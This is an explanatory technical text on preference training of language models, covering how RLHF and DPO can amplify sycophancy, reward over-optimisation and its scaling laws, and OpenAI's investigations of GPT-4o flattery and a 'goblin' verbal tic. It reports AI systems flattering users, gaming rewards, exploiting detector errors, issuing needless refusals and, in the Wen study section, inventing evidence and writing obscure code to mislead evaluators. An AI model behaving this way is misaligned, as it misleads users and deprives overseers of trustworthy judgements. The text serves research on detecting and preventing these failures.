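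Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts against human-written ones, DPO's won about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent. People shown summaries by both preferred DPO's in 58 per cent of cases. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26 per cent. The dialogue test was less informative about PPO, because the researchers used a PPO model trained elsewhere and could not get it to beat an untuned model. These results are from 2023 and do not settle which method is better for a large model today. DPO remains attractive for practical reasons, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) names simpler implementation and more stable training as its advantages.

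### When training makes a behaviour more common

In the 30 per cent example, all agreeing answers have the same score. Real ones vary, and a few may score far above the rest. Shapira and colleagues derive a result that covers this case. Let g(y) be any measurable feature of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with a false claim and 0 if it does not. Then

Average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

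The covariance is over answers from the starting policy, and Z is again the average of e^(r/β) over those answers. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so its e^(βr) is e^(r/β) in the usual notation, and a large β there means strong optimisation.) The formula follows because the average of g after training is the starting policy's average of g × e^(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of g gives the covariance divided by Z.

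A behaviour therefore spreads if answers that show it tend to have a high exponentiated reward, whether or not anybody meant to reward it. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to

Change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is how often the starting policy shows the behaviour, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among answers that show it, and m₀ is the same average among the others. In the example with β = 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.21, m₁ is 2.66, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.50, so the change is 0.21 × 1.66/1.50, or 23 percentage points.

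The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the policy is undecided. For a policy that agrees with the false claim only 1 per cent of the time, the factor is 0.0099, and training at β = 0.5 raises the agreement rate only to 2.6 per cent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence in the right answer effectively eliminates the amplification, but this holds only while optimisation is moderate. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.1, m₁ is 134 and the same policy ends up agreeing 58 per cent of the time. Even a starting rate of 0.1 per cent would rise to 12 per cent.

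Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change, because e^(r/β) gives the highest scores enormous weight when β is small. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95 per cent of corrections score 0 and an exceptional 5 per cent score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 against 0.15. At β = 1, agreement rises from 30 per cent of the policy's answers to 37 per cent. At β = 0.5, the exceptional corrections dominate and agreement falls to 13 per cent. With the roles swapped, a few unusually persuasive agreeing answers could make a policy sycophantic even though the reward model scores corrections higher on average, and an audit that compares only average scores would miss this.

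When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β and average scores do determine its direction. For best-of-N, the change is similarly N times the covariance between g and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given answer. As N grows, only answers near the top of the ranking carry much weight.

### Tracing the gap back to the raters

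Under weak optimisation, then, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average, and under the Bradley–Terry model they do so exactly when raters' average log-odds favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues extend this result to reward models that fit the raters imperfectly. Suppose the reward model's predicted probabilities for pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer are off by ε on average, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The average score gap is then at least the raters' average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). If the average log-odds are 0.49, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.1, the gap is at least about 0.27, so the reward must also favour agreement on average. This guarantee fails if the error is large enough, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' log-odds favour agreement but the fitted scores favour correction.

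This bias is a preference for answers that agree with the user, so raters can favour a left-wing answer to a left-wing user and a right-wing answer to a right-wing one. Balancing the dataset between opposing opinions will not remove it, because the reward model can still learn to score agreement highly.

The bias may arise because a supportive answer seems kinder, or because raters share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such data produces more sycophantic policies, but they have not tested this. Cheng and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in a dispute, which is consistent with the conjecture.

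### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used prompts from SycophancyEval, a test built on factual questions from sources such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers: a DeBERTa model with about 0.4 billion parameters, a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and the 7-billion-parameter Beaver.

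On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than answers that corrected the user. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but it favoured agreement often enough that optimisation will make a policy worse on a large minority of questions.

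Answers written to support the user may also sound warmer or more assured. The researchers did not control for length or tone, so some of the gap may reflect style rather than agreement. A few prompts also contain no real error, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The second experiment tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. The researchers divided the prompts by whether sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers had the higher average score, then ran best-of-N sampling on a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less so on the others. This result is partly built into the design, because the same reward model was used to divide the prompts and select the answers. But the gap was measured on answers that a different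 language model had been instructed to write in each style, and it still predicted the direction of change for answers that the Llama model gave without such instructions.

A version of the same Llama model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one across the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the theory because the researchers took both versions from an open-source project and did not train the PPO version on the rewards they had measured. The comparison therefore cannot show that those rewards caused the increase.

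### The smallest correction that stops the rise

Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that interferes with the rest of the training as little as possible. Among all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the starting policy did, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from π*. They prove that there is exactly one, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false claim:

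λ = β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀

Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer divides its weight by e^(λ/β), and this value of λ makes the two groups' average weights equal again. In the 30 per cent example, λ is 0.49 whatever β is, and the policy stays at 30 per cent. In the example with exceptional corrections, λ is 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 0.5, where training already reduces agreement without a subtraction. Because λ is the same for all agreeing answers, the reward still distinguishes clear corrections from muddled ones, and polite agreement from rude agreement.

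The correction stops sycophancy from rising but doesn't reduce the sycophancy already there. Yang and colleagues found that small open models were nearly as sycophantic before preference training as after it, so a penalty of this size would leave most of the problem in place in such models. Developers who want less agreement than they started with must choose a larger λ and accept a policy further from π*. They are also likely to use a single λ for all prompts, since calculating one for each takes too much computation. A single λ holds average agreement steady while agreement rises on some prompts and falls on others.

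To apply the penalty, developers need to detect during training that the user's claim is false and that the answer endorses it. If they checked only for endorsement, they would also penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. Endorsement is difficult to detect because an answer can endorse a claim through what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, a small trained classifier, or a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. They warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

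Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in five, so that 6 per cent of the starting policy's answers agree undetected, 24 per cent agree and have 0.49 deducted from their reward, and 70 per cent are corrections. At β = 0.5 the trained policy agrees 36 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent without the penalty. At β = 0.1 it agrees 92 per cent of the time, but the detector misses nearly all of these answers, so the detected rate of agreement falls from 24 per cent to under 3 per cent.

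Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this general kind. They trained a linear probe on the activations of UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, to produce a sycophancy score, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then asked the language model OpenChat-3.5 for feedback on 300 poems, using best-of-N sampling with N up to 32. For each poem, they made one request in which the user liked it, one in which the user disliked it and one in which the user gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged which feedback was the most positive, and the researchers counted how often liking or disliking the poem led to more positive feedback than giving no opinion. As N increased, the user's opinion influenced the feedback more with the original reward and less with the corrected one.

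Shapira and colleagues regard this as empirical support for their penalty, but it supports only the broad idea. A poem has no correct verdict, so the probe never had to detect a false claim. It also gave extra reward to answers it scored as independent-minded, which goes beyond cancelling a rise in sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle, and they left for future work how much the method harms other qualities. Neither team trained a policy with the minimal correction, so it is untested whether that correction preserves the rest of what RLHF teaches.

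## Deciding how far to optimise

A policy trained against a reward model usually improves for a while and then gets worse, even as its reward score keeps rising. Training past the turning point is called over-optimisation. Developers cannot detect this from the score, so they need another measure of quality to decide when to stop.

### A gold model in place of people

To find the turning point, researchers have to measure quality many times during optimisation, and asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of them to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N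 sampling or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the gold score starts at zero, the curves that fitted best were

Best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Here *a* sets the initial rate of improvement and *b* sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

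If the quality of answers follows a bell curve and N is large, the best of N answers is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. The KL divergence of best-of-N is close to ln N, so even a perfect reward model would produce gains proportional to d, the square root of that divergence.

An imperfect reward model does worse than a perfect one because choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the model has overrated. But if its errors were independent of quality and followed a bell curve, they would only slow the improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

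### Where the curve peaks

If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-N, the gold score is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Reaching that divergence takes about 150 samples, according to the usual best-of-N formula, ln N − (N − 1)/N.

| Samples, N | KL divergence, nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
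| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The curve is flat near the top, so stopping early loses little. With 25 samples, a developer gets 94 per cent of the available gain using a sixth of the computation.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = a/b − 1. With the same a and b, this gives d = 20, or about 400 nats. If b were a third larger, the peak would move to 55 nats, whereas the best-of-N peak would move only from 4 nats to 2.25. A small error in estimating b can therefore put the stopping point for reinforcement learning far from the true peak.

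Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method is little guide to the right limit for the other. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

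These experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. If people prefer flattering answers and the gold model has learned to score them highly, a flattering policy will look like a success.

### How the limit depends on the data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, tried values of N up to 8,192 with each, and recorded the highest gold score.

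That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation between proxies when the labels had no noise, and about 95 per cent when noise had reversed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

Their theory treats optimisation as choosing among answers whose quality follows a bell curve. The average gain over the starting policy can be no more than

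σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL limit, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the ceiling. When K is smaller, the developer is leaving improvement unused. When the data term is smaller, moving the policy further cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, by about 0.7 nats each time the number of comparisons doubles.

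This rule can be used to adjust a limit that already works, but not to set the first one. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies. They selected from finished answers or reweighted them, so the figure of 0.7 nats may be far too small for PPO. They added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit they credit to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts.

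### DPO and ensembles

DPO can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard for evaluating DPO and related methods, and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop win rates from falling, and may have made the fall worse.

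*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimises less than a 1-billion-parameter one under these methods. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models are harder to exploit, which helps reconcile this finding with the earlier result on policy size. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation can begin before the first pass through the data is complete, so limiting training to one pass does not reliably prevent it.

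Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) did to address this problem. Suppose three reward models give a sound answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and give a strange one 5.0, 0.8 and 0.5. The strange answer has the higher average, 2.1 against 2.0, because one model's mistaken 5.0 outweighs the two low scores. If the developer uses the lowest score instead, the sound answer ranks higher, with 1.9 against 0.5. Neither averaging nor taking the lowest score helps with an error that all three models share, such as overrating confident answers because the same raters favoured them.

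### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add b × d × log k to the gold score, assuming a and b stayed the same and the distances in each round added up. Under this formula, going from one round to two would raise the gold score more than twice as much as going from three to four.

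Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, mostly 70-million-parameter proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared new answers for 1,000 instructions. After one round, the gold score collapsed once KL divergence passed about 200 nats, falling below its starting level. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model stayed above that level even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

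Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample, although training on the growing pool took longer each round. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, however, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest one came close to pooling the data.

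Restarting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, partly because their answers had become too uniform for further training to find better ones. A bad habit can persist even when a new reward model scores it correctly, if the policy no longer produces the alternative. Wolf and colleagues used very small models, so the number of useful rounds may differ for large ones.

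### When a KL penalty protects

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it does not necessarily make each step better. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient, β, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Limiting the distance helps only if a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot do much damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true utility plus an error, and shows that the possible damage depends on how common extreme errors are. The error is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Very large errors are then rare, but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve.

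Suppose an answer has a score of x, almost all of it error. A policy can raise its average reward by 1 by giving that answer with probability 1/x. If the answer's starting probability was q, the KL divergence from the starting policy is approximately (1/x) × ln((1/x)/q).

| Score of the answer, x | KL cost if q = 1/x² (heavy tail) | KL cost if q = e^(−x) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 nats | 0.95 nats |
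| 1,000 | 0.0069 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000014 nats | 1.00 nats |

With a light tail, the extra reward always requires about 1 nat of KL divergence. With a heavy tail, the required divergence can be arbitrarily small, so a strict KL limit does not rule out a huge reward that comes entirely from error. Increasing β doesn't help either, because the optimal policy's formula divides by Z, the starting policy's average of e^(r/β), and this average is infinite for every β when the reward is heavy-tailed.

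Kwa and colleagues prove that policies exist with arbitrarily high reward, almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no more utility than it. They do not prove that training will find such a policy, and it may not, because the answers involved may be too rare to turn up.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the best policy's utility grow without bound. They admit, however, that the independence assumption seems not to hold in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on the longest answers, and those answers also differ in quality. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell even without evidence of heavy tails, so light tails alone do not make strong optimisation safe.

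Two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, though its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These checks measured the reward, which is only indirect evidence about its error. Developers can remove the heavy-tail problem by capping the score, although a policy can still exploit errors below the cap.

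### When the evaluator is the weak point

Gao and colleagues assumed a gold standard that optimisation could not corrupt. In practice the gold standard is often a person with only a few minutes to judge, and a policy may learn to convince that person without getting better at the task.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on reading comprehension and programming, where they could check the answers independently. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a roughly 5,000-token passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and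 did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained with PPO on three rewards, two for reading and one for programming. One reading reward came from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other came from votes on Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. The programming reward was based only on the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. In the table, approval is how often evaluators accepted an answer. The last column covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

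| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. With the reward based on task judgements, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They were trying at least as hard as before, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but often passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers trained on true correctness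 instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people much less often.

The main challenge to this result is that the experiment may not represent ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models did not see the passages. Because the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, persuasion was the obvious way to score well. In the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the prompts and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

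Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the Arena-based reward, a newer Llama model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but again left out part of the text, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from providing the full text. Wen's team replied that they had left text out deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long documents either.

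This defence has some force, since developers use RLHF on tasks that raters cannot fully check. But the published paper did not mention the missing text and presented the setup as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured whether the repaired model's errors would still mislead people. The original results are good evidence that optimisation can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward cannot detect the truth, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the reward can detect it.

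### Signs during a run and what to do about them

To detect over-optimisation, developers need a measure that the policy is not training on. As Lambert explains, an over-optimised policy really has become better at earning reward, even on prompts it has never seen, so checking the reward model's score on new prompts does not reveal the problem. Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with both. A widening gap between the two scores suggests that the policy is exploiting errors peculiar to the model it was optimised against.

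But both halves come from the same raters, so this check misses biases the raters share. Developers also need tasks with verified answers and people with enough time to check them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and checks of calibration, meaning whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If approval rises while verified accuracy stays flat, as in Wen's experiment, collecting more of the same human judgements will only make the model look as if it is improving.

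| Score used in training | Second reward model | Verified quality | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Rising | Continue |
| Rising | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Return to an earlier checkpoint and collect fresh comparisons |
| Rising | Rising | Flat or falling | Stop and change how people judge, for example by giving them more time or better tools |

Lambert lists several signs of over-optimisation that appear in the text itself: stock phrases, repetition, excessive apology and needless refusals. Average scores can hide problems, so developers should also look at the highest-scoring answers separately. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores every 300 training steps, and found mismatches at high KL divergence that the averages did not show.

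Early measurements can help predict the peak. For best-of-N, the gold score divided by d should fall in a straight line as d increases. In the earlier example, this ratio is 0.80 with four samples and 0.625 with 25. A line through those two points gives a = 1 and b = 0.25, which predicts the peak at d = 2 without any measurements beyond it. Real measurements are noisy, so more than two points are needed. For reinforcement learning, the ratio should form a straight line when plotted against log d, but the peak is so sensitive to b that a prediction is only a guide to where to measure more often.

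If verified quality has levelled off, the developer should keep the checkpoint from just before it did. If quality peaks between two evaluations, the developer can raise β so that the policy settles closer to its starting point. Neither step repairs the reward model, so if the policy still needs to improve, the developer should collect new comparisons.

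## Tracing a fault in a released model back to its reward

When a fault appears after release, the developer has to work backwards through several rewards and many training datasets, any of which could have caused it. OpenAI has published accounts of two such investigations, one into an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and the other into a habit of mentioning goblins in models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. Outsiders cannot inspect the rewards or the training data in either case, so they have to separate what OpenAI measured from what it inferred.

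### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out the update to ChatGPT on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

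OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it did not say what that signal measured.

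Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the old reward scores an answer that agrees with a false claim 0.5 below one that corrects it, and each of three changes raises the agreeing answer's score by 0.2. With one change, the agreeing answer still scores 0.3 below the correction, and training at β = 0.1 cuts the rate of agreement from 30 to 2 per cent. With all three, it scores 0.1 above the correction, and the same training raises the rate from 30 to 54 per cent.

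OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It did not publish the obvious test, a comparison between the update and a version trained without the thumbs reward. Its statements also leave some doubt about what was new, because *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, describes thumbs ratings as already part of the company's training.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges users liked. This supports the company's account but is not an independent check, because it describes the same internal investigation.

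The thumbs reward may not explain all of the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept that version to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding.

### Why the tests before release missed it

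OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because the update had trained the model on thumbs ratings, good ratings were weak evidence that it had improved in any other way. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's stated approach.

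Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI launched the update because of the favorable user results and later called this the wrong decision.

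Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It says this quickly reduced much of the harm, but gives no figures. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. Behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch even when the A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, let some users try models early and publish known limitations with each update. Outsiders cannot see how strictly it applies these rules. The commercial pressure to please users continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo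 that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### Sycophancy in OpenAI's later models

Independent tests suggest that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was an improvement on GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested models through the ChatGPT interface and found that GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o and pushed back more. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, and was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back.

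GPT-5 also did best of four models in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), a test of advice on dementia care. The researchers scored answers on seven criteria, such as whether they mentioned the risks of deceiving a patient. GPT-5 met all seven at first but averaged 4.0 under the strongest pressure from the user, while Mistral Large fell from 6.0 to 0.2.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared many models by release date and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. Every model gave more considerations in favour of the user's position than against it. About 65 per cent of the models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, though that average does not show how sycophantic GPT-5.2 was by itself.

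A single model's results can also vary widely with the form of the test. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), GPT-5.4-Mini gave sycophantic answers to image questions between 18 and 79 per cent of the time in single-turn tests, depending on the kind of pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that levels of sycophancy differ substantially depending on whether users phrase a claim as a question or an assertion. The independent benchmark Syco-bench has separate tests for taking the user's side, mirroring opinions, favouring the user's ideas and accepting delusions. Models' results on these tests are only weakly correlated, with correlations below 0.3 according to *PARROT* (2025).

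Even repeating a test may not settle the matter. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reran 14 prompts from an earlier benchmark about two months later. GPT-4o behaved much as before, but GPT-5's balance of good and bad behaviour reversed. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, but outsiders could not verify this.

None of these studies reports results for GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* describes one journalist's five informal tests of a recent ChatGPT. The chatbot refused to endorse a myth about the brain and advised against quitting a secure job to build an app, but it readily told her she was more intelligent than average. These results are anecdotal, but they illustrate why a model tested only on factual questions could seem less sycophantic than it is.

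### The creature metaphors

In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company was not alarmed until GPT-5.4, when creature words became even more common.

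The first clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as common in a Nerdy response as in any other. But Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, so the prompt alone might have caused the difference.

OpenAI therefore took answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers containing either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

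Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both mentions of goblins and high scores. But it doesn't show that the word itself raised the score, because answers that mention goblins may also have been more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by deleting the word "goblin" from an answer and scoring it again.

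The company also did not publish the size of the score difference, but a small one could be enough to cause a large increase. If every creature answer scored 0.1 higher than every other answer, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a creature answer by 2.7, which for a rare word is a rise of about 170 per cent.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions came from other responses. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though it started from a much lower level without it.

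A habit rewarded on some prompts can spread to others because a network uses the same parameters for all of them. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty treats each prompt separately, so it would not predict any increase in creature words where the reward never applied. OpenAI concluded that the habit of using these words had transferred from the Nerdy training. A second reward that favoured creature words everywhere would produce the same pattern, but the company's comparison of rewards makes that less likely.

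The habit could also spread through fine-tuning data. Developers often use a model's own answers in later supervised fine-tuning. If reinforcement learning has made goblins more common in those answers, the next round of fine-tuning trains the model to mention them. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

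OpenAI observed the words in the data and the increase in GPT-5.5. The causal link between them is an inference, because the company didn't report a training run without those examples. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the underlying counts.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a habit can spread. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins, with either a persona prompt or no special prompt. The table shows how often the trained models mentioned goblins.

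| Fine-tuning | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No special prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No special prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

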